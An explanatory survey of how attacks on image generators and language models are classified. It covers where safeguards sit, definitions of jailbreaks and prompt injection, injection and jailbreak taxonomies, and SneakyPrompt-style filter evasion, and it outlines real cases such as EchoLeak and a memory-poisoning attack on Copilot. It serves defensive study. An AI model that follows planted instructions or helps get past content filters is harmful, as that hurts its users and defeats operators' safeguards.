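# How attacks on text-to-image generators are classified

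## How do image generators work, and where are their safeguards?

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written description. An image editer changes an existing picture, usually following a written instruction. Both are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI says its users make 4 billion images a week (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). The companies that run these services forbid some pictures, such as sexual images and deceptive pictures of real people, and build safeguards to stop them. A safeguard can be any part of the system that helps do this, from a list of banned words to a change in the model itself.

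People still get around the safeguards, and security researchers have classified the ways they do it. Much of the researchers' vocabulary comes from work on language models. In that work, a "jailbreak" is defined by its goal (getting content that the safeguards should refuse) and a "prompt injection" by its method (getting the model to treat an attacker's material as an instruction). Whether these terms fit image generators depends on how a generator turns a request into a picture.

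Suppose an image service forbids only pictures of red balloons. A user asks it for a picture of a birthday party with a red balloon above the table.

### From words to pixels

Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone can download and run, is the design researchers know best. As a diffusion model, it starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture is left. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder, whose second half, the decoder, produces the pixels.

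The birthday request goes first to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, to convert the prompt into a set of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so users don't need to find one exact wording. This is also a problem for the operator, because a prompt can describe a red balloon without using either word and still get numbers close to those of a prompt that names one.

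The numbers then guide the denoising network. To train that network, the developers compressed each picture in a large collection into a compact form, called its latent representation, and added random noise to it in many small steps. They adjusted the network until it could estimate the noise in any of these noisy versions, measuring its error as the squared difference between the added noise and the estimate. To generate a picture, the system starts with a latent representation made only of noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise that the network estimates.

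The prompt acts at every one of these steps. The network makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt's numbers and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The guidance scale α is greater than 1, which pushes the picture further towards what the prompt describes. If α were 1, the formula would return just the estimate made with the prompt. After the last step, the decoder expands the compact form into pixels, producing the picture of the party with its balloon.

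This loop has no step that can refuse a prompt. The prompt steers the image, and the loop produces a picture whatever the prompt is. A service that wants to refuse a request has to do so outside the loop. Alternatively, it can change the network so that the network draws something else.

In their survey of papers up to June 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks and defences used Stable Diffusion. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four systems but still used Stable Diffusion version 1.4 for the comparison with earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has generated over 12 billion images in total, about as many as OpenAI now generates in three weeks. Much of the evidence on attacks therefore concerns a simpler system than the ones most people now use.

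### Models that both read and draw

In newer systems, a language model often processes the request first. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. In one, a language model interprets the request and passes the result to a separate generator, such as a diffusion model. In the other, a single transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, both interprets the request and generates the image.

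*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides the field more finely. Some models split images into tokens, the small units they also use for text, and predict them one after another. Others process text and images in one transformer but still produce the image by diffusion. In a third group, which includes Qwen-Image, a model that reads text and images passes its internal representations to a separate diffusion network. Labels differ between surveys, and *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) sorts models into diffusion-based, autoregressive (one token after another) and hybrid designs. For security, the labels matter less than how much a system interprets its input before it starts generating the image.

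The large commercial services have moved towards generating images with models that also handle text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described its new image generation as embedded in the GPT-4o model itself, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* explained that users could refine a picture through conversation. A year later, OpenAI added a "thinking mode", which its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes as using reasoning and live web search to turn a basic prompt into a researched and planned picture. In Images 2.6, released in November 2026, developers can set how much the model plans a scene before generating it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a model that takes in text and images and returns both. Google has since released a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, which is now in its Google Pics editor,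 according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

When a language model fills in details before the generator starts, the generator receives a different text from the one the user wrote, and a filter that checks only the user's text can miss what the model added. For example, if a user of the balloon service asks only for a cheerful birthday party, the language model may well add a red balloon. Web search adds material that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

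A model that can recognise a red balloon in a photograph may not recognise one that it is drawing. According to *DiFuse* (2026), what such a model extracts from its input guides the drawing, but the intermediate stages of the drawing rarely feed back into the part that interprets.

Image editors take a picture as well as text, and an attacker can use either, as Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*. The picture can also carry part of the request. OpenAI lets users mark the spot they want changed, and Google DeepMind tests its model on edits that users draw as doodles. Sun and colleagues also note that editors working token by token read and regenerate the entire picture even for a small change, so a faint detail in one corner can affect the result.

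### Where the safeguards sit

Mustafa and colleagues note that companies disclose little about how they moderate images, and they call their diagram of a typical pipeline a "conceptual abstraction". It shows where checks could be placed but does not describe any particular service.

Their pipeline has two prompt filters, which run before the generator. The first compares the prompt with rules and a list of keywords; on the balloon service, it would catch the words "red balloon". The second is a semantic check that uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to estimate whether the prompt describes something forbidden, whatever its wording. An output filter then examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

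Developers build other safeguards into the model itself before anyone uses it. They can filter the training pictures, or train the model further with examples and feedback. Google DeepMind lists both methods for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, along with safety filters in the product around it. Developers can also alter a finished model's internals so that it no longer produces a given concept, which researchers call concept removal. On a balloon service with concept removal, a request for a red balloon might produce a blue one, or a party with no balloon at all. None of these methods fully deletes a concept. Even a model trained without pictures of red balloons has been trained on pictures of balloons and of red things, and may be able to combine the two.

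Zhang and colleagues separate "external" safeguards, which detect or correct a prompt before it enters the model, from "internal" ones, which modify the model's parameters and features. The division is useful, but output filters fit neither definition. They also judged that the defences of the time worked fairly well against prompts that named the forbidden content and less well against prompts that avoided naming it.

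Since then at least one company has put a far more capable model in charge of checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that examines each request and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt and the company's policies, then checks all text and pictures going into the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. The system also analyses an input picture together with its prompt, to catch malicious edits. This is recognisably the pipeline of Mustafa and colleagues, with two differences: OpenAI mentions no keyword list, and it checks pictures on the way in as well as on the way out. Some enforcement comes later still. For biological misuse, OpenAI reviews conversations after the fact and suspends some accounts. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety*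 index already lists a separate card for Images 2.6.)

The same document includes rare figures on how the layers work together. OpenAI ran prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images through the whole system. With the more precise of its two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The results varied by subject. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of the prompts and turned 10.4% into harmless pictures; for political content, it blocked 9.2% and turned 90.4% into harmless pictures.

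OpenAI chose the prompts, the test set was fixed, and an automated process graded the results, so the 1.09% does not measure the failure rate in everyday use or estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve by adapting. The 77% also does not show whether a picture came out harmless because the model avoided the forbidden content or because the prompt was poor.

An image generator may answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture, which has no exact counterpart in the usual account of a chatbot's refusal. Developers train a language model on sample answers and human preferences, which Liu and colleagues describe as the main defence for such models. The refusal is text that the model writes in place of an answer, and it is often a single decision by a single model. On the balloon service, the language model at the front may decline the request, a prompt filter may block it, the generator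 may draw a blue balloon, or the output filter may withhold a perfect red one. The user gets no red balloon in any of these cases, but an attacker would have to overcome a different obstacle in each, and a trick that defeats a word list has no effect on a check of the finished picture.

Text services also have outside monitors, so the difference is one of degree. OpenAI compares the monitor that screens its images for biological risks with similar live systems for text. Extra checks add less protection when they tend to miss the same requests. If three checks each missed one forbidden request in ten, independently of one another, only one in a thousand would pass all three. But OpenAI uses the same reasoning model to check inputs and outputs, so a weakness in that model could weaken both checks at once.

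### Attackers, access and success

In this field, an attacker is anyone who tries to make the system act against the wishes of its operator or its user. Usually the attacker is the user, typing prompts, but in the work of Sun and colleagues the attacker supplies a doctored picture or a doctored model, and the user is the victim. The target is the system under attack, or the part of it that the attacker wants to defeat. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted attack" more narrowly, for one that gets past the safeguards to obtain forbidden content. Their "untargeted" attack only makes the picture depart from what the prompt describes, as when a few stray characters turn a birthday party into something else.

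An attacker's options depend heavily on how much of the model they can see. Zhang and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and its parameters (the numbers set by training). The attacker can then calculate how each small change to the prompt would alter the result, and search for the most effective change. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who has access to the encoder but not to the rest of the model.

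Stable Diffusion is open to white-box attack because its parameters are public. Anyone who runs it on their own computer can also leave out the filters around it. That leaves only the safeguards inside the model, which someone with the parameters can try to undo. A commercial service is normally a black box. Attackers cannot use the model's internals to calculate an effective prompt, but they can try many prompts and see which ones the service refuses.

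To compare attacks, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that count as successful under the study's stated rule. Mustafa and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the prompt and the picture both pass the service's checks and the picture shows restricted content. A prompt that passes every filter on the balloon service but produces a grey balloon is therefore a failure. Mustafa and colleagues also allow several tries per prompt, and a prompt succeeds if at least one of its images meets both conditions. Suppose an attacker sends the balloon service 100 prompts and gets four pictures for each. If 30 of the prompts each yield one red balloon, the success rate is 30%, although only 30 of the 400 pictures show what the operator forbids.

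## What do "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean for language models?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command can run a command that the visitor typed. Early applications of language models had a similar flaw. They added the user's text to the developer's instruction and sent both to the model as one text. If the user's text contained a new instruction, the model might follow it instead of the developer's.

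Later in 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro divided these attacks by aim in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to what they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker, without using the application directly, leaves an instruction in a web page or email for somebody else's assistant to read. The victim is usually the assistant's user.

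"Jailbreak" came from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Chatbot users borrowed the word for getting past a model's trained refusals, and by 2023 it had appeared in the title of a research paper, *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. Jailbreaking began as a problem for the companies that train models, while prompt injection began as a problem for people who build applications on them.

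### How the terms ran together

The same user can attempt a jailbreak or a prompt injection through the same text box. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) reported on a contest in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. They described all the attacks as jailbreaking. The word fits some of the tasks well, such as getting the model to give harmful information. For other tasks, the organisers put a restriction or a secret word in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users don't normally see), and the students had to get around the restriction or extract the secret. These tasks closely resemble what Perez and Ribeiro had called goal hijacking and prompt leaking.

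Reference works added to the confusion by disagreeing on how the terms relate. OWASP is a nonprofit whose lists of security risks many companies treat as a baseline. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* noted that people often use the terms interchangeably, then defined jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* instead calls them distinct techniques, each of which can aid the other. Willison had objected to treating the terms as the same in March 2024, in a blog post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

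### Injection needs an instruction to override

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, proposed a sharper boundary. They built PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections, and to do so they had to decide which attacks belonged in it. They start from what a language model reads, which they call its context:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is any data the application brings in, such as web pages, documents or search results. Suppose the balloon service also runs a text chatbot for planning parties, and its system prompt includes a rule against writing about red balloons. A customer asks for decoration ideas, and the chatbot looks up a web page. The model should follow s and u, and treat the web page only as information.

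In a prompt injection, the attacker places text x in the user's message (direct injection) or in the data (indirect injection), and the model mistakes x for an instruction with high authority. The response then breaks the rules in s or goes against what the user wanted in u. A customer who types an instruction cancelling the rule about red balloons is attempting a direct injection. The web page's author could attempt an indirect injection by planting an instruction to praise a particular balloon shop.

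Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as a search for the text that maximises

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

where R is the model's response, O is what the attacker wants, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O against the system's rules. The formula uses a probability because a model can answer the same input differently each time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts just 50 tokens long, so nobody can try them all. Attackers reuse a fairly small number of constructions instead.

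On this account, a jailbreak is an attack on the model's own safety training that aims to get content the model was trained to refuse. If the developers had trained the model never to write about red balloons, and someone tricked it into doing so with no system prompt in place, the attack would be only a jailbreak, because there would be no s or u for the attacker's text to override. Damianakis and Psounis hold that an attack must override one of these to be an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

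Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Making a support chatbot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, since no model is trained to refuse that. An attacker who plants a request for forbidden content in a document is doing both. Damianakis and Psounis had to apply this distinction to each of the twenty public datasets they merged into their corpus. In Agent-SafetyBench, 20 of the 24 attack templates were jailbreaks.

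The test is harder to apply to commercial chatbots, because nearly all of them have a system prompt. The formal definition of an injection requires a response that violates the policy in s or the user's intent in u. If the system prompt only set a friendly tone, an ordinary jailbreak would therefore not count as an injection. If the operator copied the model's safety rules into the system prompt, the same jailbreak on the same model would also be an injection. An outsider who cannot read the system prompt may be unable to tell whether a jailbreak is also an injection.

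Their definition of a jailbreak is also narrower than common usage. Read literally, it excludes an attack that only gets past a separate filter, because a filter is not part of the model's safety training. Other researchers, such as Mustafa and colleagues, use the word for attacks on the filters around image generators.

### Who outranks whom

One instruction can override another only if the two are ranked by authority. Damianakis and Psounis assembled such a ranking from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The trainer's hard rules and the model's safety training have absolute authority. The platform's system prompt comes next, with full authority, followed by the application developer's instructions, with high authority, and the user's message, with medium authority. The model's own earlier replies have little or no authority, depending on the company. Web pages, retrieved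 documents, uploaded files and tool results have none.

Text from a lower tier should not override an instruction from a higher one, no matter how official it sounds. Prompt injection breaks this rule among the tiers below the top one, while a jailbreak attacks the top tier. Damianakis and Psounis present this order of tiers as a summary of several companies' policies and do not claim it is a standard.

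Instructions in an uploaded document have no authority of their own, even though the user chose to upload it, and neither do instructions in text that the user quotes in a message. If the user asks the model to carry out a document's instructions, the authority comes from that request, and how far it extends depends on what the user meant.

### OWASP, NIST and MITRE

Prompt injection is again the first entry in OWASP's list for language-model applications, which was updated in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the entry covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. An input can meet this definition even if there is no instruction to override, and almost any successful jailbreak does meet it. Respan reports that OWASP still treats jailbreaking as a subset of direct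 injection, aimed specifically at making the model violate its safety protocols.

OWASP and PIAtlas disagree because OWASP defines prompt injection by a change in the model's behaviour, which includes jailbreaks, while PIAtlas defines it by a conflict between two instructions, which leaves some jailbreaks out. OWASP's definition is easier for a company that wants one list of risks and one team responsible for them. It is less useful for choosing a defence, because a stronger barrier between instructions and data does nothing against a user who asks a bare model for something it was trained to refuse.

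OWASP and PIAtlas also differ on images. Respan reports that OWASP counts images, audio and video among the inputs that can carry an injection, and that the input need not be readable by a human. Invicti (2026), another security company, reports that OWASP widened the entry to cover "cross-modal attacks". OWASP considered a wider set of categories but rejected it, reasoning that thin new ones would fragment the list without improving it. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify an instruction written in an image by its words and treat the image as the means of delivery. PIAtlas excludes adversarial perturbations that contain no readable instruction, whereas OWASP's definition can include them.

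Two other catalogues are widely used. The US standards agency NIST publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning whose current edition dates from March 2025. The nonprofit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a regularly updated catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. In the comparison by Damianakis and Psounis, both cover direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks, as OWASP does. But NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities, MITRE sorts them by tactic and technique, and OWASP's entry sorts them by how an injection arrives, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the three have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection.

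Their comparison also shows a gap in OWASP's entry, which counts jailbreaks as injections but does not cover persuasion, role-play or demands about the form of the reply. These are among the most familiar ways to jailbreak a chatbot, so someone who used the entry as a testing checklist could miss many types of jailbreak.

According to Respan, a vote of practitioners made up three quarters of OWASP's ranking, and a record of real incidents made up the other quarter. OWASP's team sorted 6,639 incidents, and prompt injection fell out of the top ten by raw count. The project's leaders think this is because companies defend against it so hard that fewer clean cases reach public databases. They may be right, but the same low count could also mean that the risk is overrated.

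### Six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed (for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address) and consider what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions: how to read the text, what source to attribute it to, how to rank it against other instructions, how to weigh the reasons given, how to judge the request within a situation, and what form the response should take. The attacker can interfere with each decision by changing a different part of the text, which gives six classes of injection.

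The table shows the share of attack templates that used each class. One column covers thirteen public benchmarks, and the other covers a sample from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences and could adapt their attacks to those defences.

| Class | What the attacker's text does | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives a command, or cancels earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
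| Structural spoofing | Imitates the format of a trusted source | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises words that the model can still understand | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | Offers a reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Puts the model in a role, a story or a special mode | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the reply, or forbids a refusal | 8% | 12% |

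A single attack can belong to several classes, because the labels apply to pieces of its text. The typical benchmark template combined two classes. The contest figures suggest that people who face a real defence rely much more on faking the source and disguising the words, and that benchmarks alone don't test defences enough against these two techniques. However, the figures come from one contest, and the sample over-represents attempts that got as far as triggering the assistant's email function. The shares also measure how often attackers used each class, not how often it worked. Only about 2% of submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their objective.

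Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assign the labels. One of them labelled 300 records by hand without seeing the model's labels. The two sets agreed closely on the six classes, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. Correcting for the differences still lowers obfuscation in the contest from 69% to 63% and social engineering from 67% to 59%. Only one person checked the labels, so it is unknown how often two people would disagree.

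To test whether their six classes were enough, Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier classifications containing 1,488 categories. They placed 779 of these in at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text arrived, and none required a seventh class. The test was not fully independent, because Damianakis and Psounis both defined the classes and decided which categories fit them. They had also already excluded goals, delivery and methods of searching for attacks, so a new form of delivery could never have produced a new class.

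That exclusion matters in practice, as their own review of thirteen publicly disclosed attacks shows. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, and none needed more than three classes. In many of them, the clever part was the delivery. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, reached the assistant through an email the system retrieved automatically, so the victim did not have to click anything. The email was worded as if for its human recipient, which helped it get past a filter that looked for instructions to an AI.

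Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions for adding a class of attack. The attack must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique within one of those classes. It must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and countering it must require a different kind of defense.

### Seven families of jailbreak, and two causes

Many of these constructions, including role-play, forbidding refusals and adding strings of meaningless characters, began in jailbreak research and now also appear in injections. The overlap is clear in the taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues, who sort jailbreaks into seven families by how a prompt gets around the safeguards.

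In impersonation, the attacker gives the model a role or a fictional setting in which its usual limits seem not to apply. In privilege escalation, the attacker pretends to have special rights, for instance by announcing that the model is in developer mode. Persuasion includes appeals to logic, authority, emotion or urgency, as well as repeating the request. In cognitive overload, the attacker buries the request among distractions or breaks it into parts for the model to reassemble. Encoding and obfuscation change how the request is worded or how it looks, for example through misspellings, odd spacing or paraphrase. The two remaining families are goal conflict and data poisoning. "Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues use the term in a taxonomy of prompt attacks.

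Several families match a PIAtlas class almost exactly. Impersonation corresponds to scenario framing, and persuasion to social engineering. PIAtlas splits privilege escalation across three classes. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, a fake system tag is structural spoofing, and an announcement that the model has entered a new mode is scenario framing. Giarrusso and colleagues group these attacks by what the attacker pretends to have, while Damianakis and Psounis separate them by which part of the text makes the attack work. A defender might want the second grouping because software can strip out a fake tag much more easily than it can recognise a false claim.

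Giarrusso and colleagues annotated 1,364 conversations from their contest, which averaged about three hostile prompts each. Many attacks developed over several messages, and no single message needed to look dangerous. But the attackers were students who each had two hours to attack one small model, so the attack families are better evidence of what people try than of what works against the strongest systems.

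Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes for the failure of safety training in 2023, which Giarrusso and colleagues take up. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to refuse certain requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, a user can make a refusal less likely by demanding that every answer begin with an enthusiastic yes, because the model is trained to follow instructions about format.

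The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many kinds of text, including rare languages and simple codes, but its safety training covers far fewer. An attacker can therefore word a request in a form that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. Giarrusso and colleagues use this to explain their encoding family, and Damianakis and Psounis explain obfuscation in nearly the same way. Both causes concern how developers train a model, so neither explains how a prompt gets past a plain list of banned words.

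### The same words in a different context

All of these schemes classify what the attacker writes. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that this is not enough for indirect injection. In their example, a document contains an order to send a finished report to a certain address. The order is just part of the content to summarize if the user has asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system that reads it.

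They describe an attack along nine dimensions, each with two possible values. They included a dimension only if it captured a distinction that no other dimension fully expresses, and if changing its value made a real difference to defence, for example to whether an existing defence works, what it has to observe or where it has to intervene.

| Dimension | Possible values | Why it matters for defence |
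|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted, under the system's own policy | Limits on untrusted sources do not stop an attack from a trusted one |
| Fragmentation | One piece or several | A filter that checks each piece separately can miss the whole |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden in a given view | A reviewer cannot reject text that the screen does not show |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly, or only after decoding or translation | The model may understand what a filter or reviewer cannot |
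| Conditionality | Always active, or active only under a stated condition | A test that does not meet the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state modification | One-off, or a lasting change to memory or settings | Deleting the original text does not delete a stored rule |
| Topic relation | Unrelated or related to the user's subject | A related instruction resembles material the user asked for |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the system takes, or only their content | An expected payment can still go to the wrong account |
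| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | A correct answer can accompany an unauthorised action |

Two values for each of nine dimensions make 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of every one. A real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why they keep some of the dimensions separate. The attack was hidden in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then asked whether the summary was helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. The attack was conditional, because it depended on a reply, and it also modified the agent's state. A defence that examined only the first response would have missed the attack, because the summary itself was good.

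Existing tests rarely cover cases like this. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on attacks that are visible, readable, unconditional and complete in one piece, and that don't target the agent's memory. Even with all nine combined, 13% of the possible pairings of values from different dimensions had no test. They chose the benchmarks for variety, so the figure applies only to those nine.

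Both studies include an attack on Claude's computer-use feature that was disclosed in 2024. A user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command in coded form. Damianakis and Psounis label the attack as instruction manipulation, obfuscation and scenario framing, the last because the text falsely claimed that the computer was a test environment. Chang and colleagues record that the source was untrusted, that a reader would have needed to decode the command, and that the command was presented as a step in the task the user had requested. Their labels don't cover the false claim about the test environment, and PIAtlas has no label for the link with the user's task.

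The schemes can label the same attack differently. When attackers write instructions in invisible characters, Damianakis and Psounis call it obfuscation. Chang and colleagues call it hidden but directly interpretable, because anyone could read the words once software revealed them. Chang and colleagues' scheme also excludes anything users type themselves, so it doesn't cover a customer who tries to persuade the balloon service's chatbot to break its rules.

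## How have researchers classified attacks on image generators?

Schemes for language models sort attacks mainly by the text the attacker writes. Most researchers who study image generators started instead from adversarial machine learning, an older field whose best-known experiments concern image classifiers. In a typical experiment, someone changes a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier mislabels it. Researchers in that field usually ask what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model and how large a change the attack needs. Each scheme for image generators covers only some of these questions, so two schemes can describe the same attack in different words.

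SneakyPrompt, presented at a security conference in 2024, is a good test case because nearly every survey covers it. The program searches for prompts that get past a filter. On the balloon service, it would start with a prompt that the filter blocks for naming a red balloon. It would replace the blocked words with other strings, usually meaningless ones, and check whether the new prompt got through and how closely the picture matched the forbidden one. It chooses what to try next by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which better results earn a higher score.

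SneakyPrompt is now mainly of historical interest. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it with 95 prompts for sexual content. It succeeded with 28 against a keyword filter on an old version of Stable Diffusion, but with only one against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Their own newer attack succeeded with 67 of the 95 on Gemini 3 Pro, so SneakyPrompt's low score is poor evidence that the model is safe. The score may also understate what SneakyPrompt can do, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to get the best results from an old one.

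### Aim, knowledge and the size of the change

Zhang and colleagues describe their 2024 survey as the first in-depth review of attacks on text-to-image diffusion models. They classify attacks by aim, by the attacker's knowledge, and by the size of the change to the prompt. A "targeted" attack gets forbidden content past the safeguards, while an "untargeted" one only spoils the picture. A character-level attack alters, adds or removes characters within a word, a word-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes whole words, and a sentence-level attack rewrites the prompt. SneakyPrompt, for example, is a targeted, black-box, word-level attack.

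*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) uses a simpler version of the size scale, in which token-level attacks replace a few sensitive words and prompt-level attacks replace entire sentences. The paper classifies SneakyPrompt as a token-level attack and says such attacks often produce unnatural text, which detection systems can spot more easily.

The scale can be hard to apply. One attack in the survey by Zhang and colleagues adds five random characters to the end of a prompt. They count this as word-level, presumably because the characters form a new, meaningless word. They also treat smaller changes as harder to notice, which is only partly true. Having a language model rewrite the whole prompt is the largest change on the scale, but the result can read like an ordinary request, while a single string of gibberish is easy to spot. Of the targeted attacks they reviewed, only the four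 that used a language model avoided ungrammatical prompts.

Classifying attacks by how much they change the prompt has another drawback when the target is a safeguard, because the comparison requires an original prompt that names the forbidden thing, and the service may never receive that original. A filter can judge whether a prompt looks odd, but it can't tell how far the prompt is from one the attacker never sent. The measure makes more sense for untargeted attacks, which alter a prompt that was harmless to begin with.

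When Zhang and colleagues discuss targeted attacks in detail, they also sort them by the safeguard the attacker has to beat. In this part of the survey, "external" safeguards include filters on both the prompt and the finished picture, while "internal" safeguards are changes to the model, such as concept removal. A third group, "black-box safeguards", covers the undisclosed protections of services such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3. This group is defined by what the attacker knows rather than by where the safeguard is, so it can overlap with the other two, as a commercial service can have both external and internal safeguards.

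The attacker's task depends on the type of safeguard. To get past a prompt filter, the attacker must keep the forbidden words out of the prompt. Concept removal involves no word list, so the attacker can name a red balloon openly but must still get the altered model to draw one. Zhang and colleagues place SneakyPrompt among the attacks on external safeguards. It is one of only two automated attacks in that group that account for image filters as well as text filters.

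### Where the attacker gets information

Liu and colleagues cover models that produce text, sound and video as well as pictures. They sort attacks into four levels: input, encoder, generator and output.

At the input level, the attacker only writes a prompt, perhaps with help from a language model. At the encoder level, the attacker has access to the encoder and looks for an innocent-looking prompt that the encoder converts into nearly the same numbers as a forbidden one. At the generator level, the attacker has access to the whole model. At the output level, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but uses each response to revise the prompt.

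SneakyPrompt is an output-level attack in this scheme, even though it changes only the prompt. The level describes where the attacker gets information, not which part of the system the attack changes or defeats. An attack on an output filter can also be input-level. Liu and colleagues put an early attack on Stable Diffusion's image filter at the input level because it works by adding unrelated details to the prompt and does not depend on feedback.

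The levels largely correspond to how much the attacker knows about the system. In the summary table by Liu and colleagues, every input-level or output-level attack is black-box, every encoder-level attack is gray-box and every generator-level attack is white-box. The levels also separate black-box attackers who use the system's responses from those who don't. An operator might care about that distinction because an input-level attack may need only one request, while an attacker who learns from responses has to send a series of related requests, which the service can watch for or limit in length.

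Liu and colleagues subdivide each level by technique. Output-level attackers may search through candidate prompts, as SneakyPrompt does, or estimate the effect of small changes by comparing the results of nearly identical requests. They may also work towards the forbidden picture over several turns of conversation. One input-level technique, confusingly named "transfer injection", moves a request from text into another medium, for example by writing it inside a picture. It does not require overriding anyone's instructions.

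### A formula for jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues also define a jailbreak mathematically, as the solution to this problem:

maximise E[S_harm(M(x))], subject to S_tox(x) < ε

Here, x is an input from a set that the attacker chooses, M is the generative model, and M(x) is the picture it makes from x. S_harm scores how harmful the picture is, and S_tox scores the input's "manifest toxicity", or how obvious it is from the input that the request is forbidden. To avoid the filter, the input's toxicity score has to stay below the threshold ε. E is the average over the attacker's inputs. The attacker wants to make the average harm as high as possible while keeping manifest toxicity below ε.

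Suppose that on the balloon service both scores run from 0 to 1, "harm" means breaking the rule about red balloons, and ε is 0.5. A prompt that names a red balloon might have a toxicity of 0.9, which is above ε, so the attacker can't use it, whatever picture it would produce. A prompt for a grey balloon might score 0.1 for toxicity but 0 for harm. An indirect description of a red balloon, with a toxicity of 0.2 and an average harm of 0.7, is the best of the three for the attacker.

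In a text-to-image generator, the filter scores the words of the prompt, while the harm score applies to the picture. The attacker looks for prompts that the filter accepts but that produce harmful pictures. The formula expresses this well, but it relies on several assumptions.

One assumption is that somebody can score harm from the picture alone. This is easy for red balloons but harder for a realistic picture of a politician, which may be satire or deception depending on how people use it. The score also has to follow a particular operator's rules, since a red balloon would count as harmless on any other service. If the scorer is a model, an attacker who maximises its score may end up with pictures that score highly without breaking the rules.

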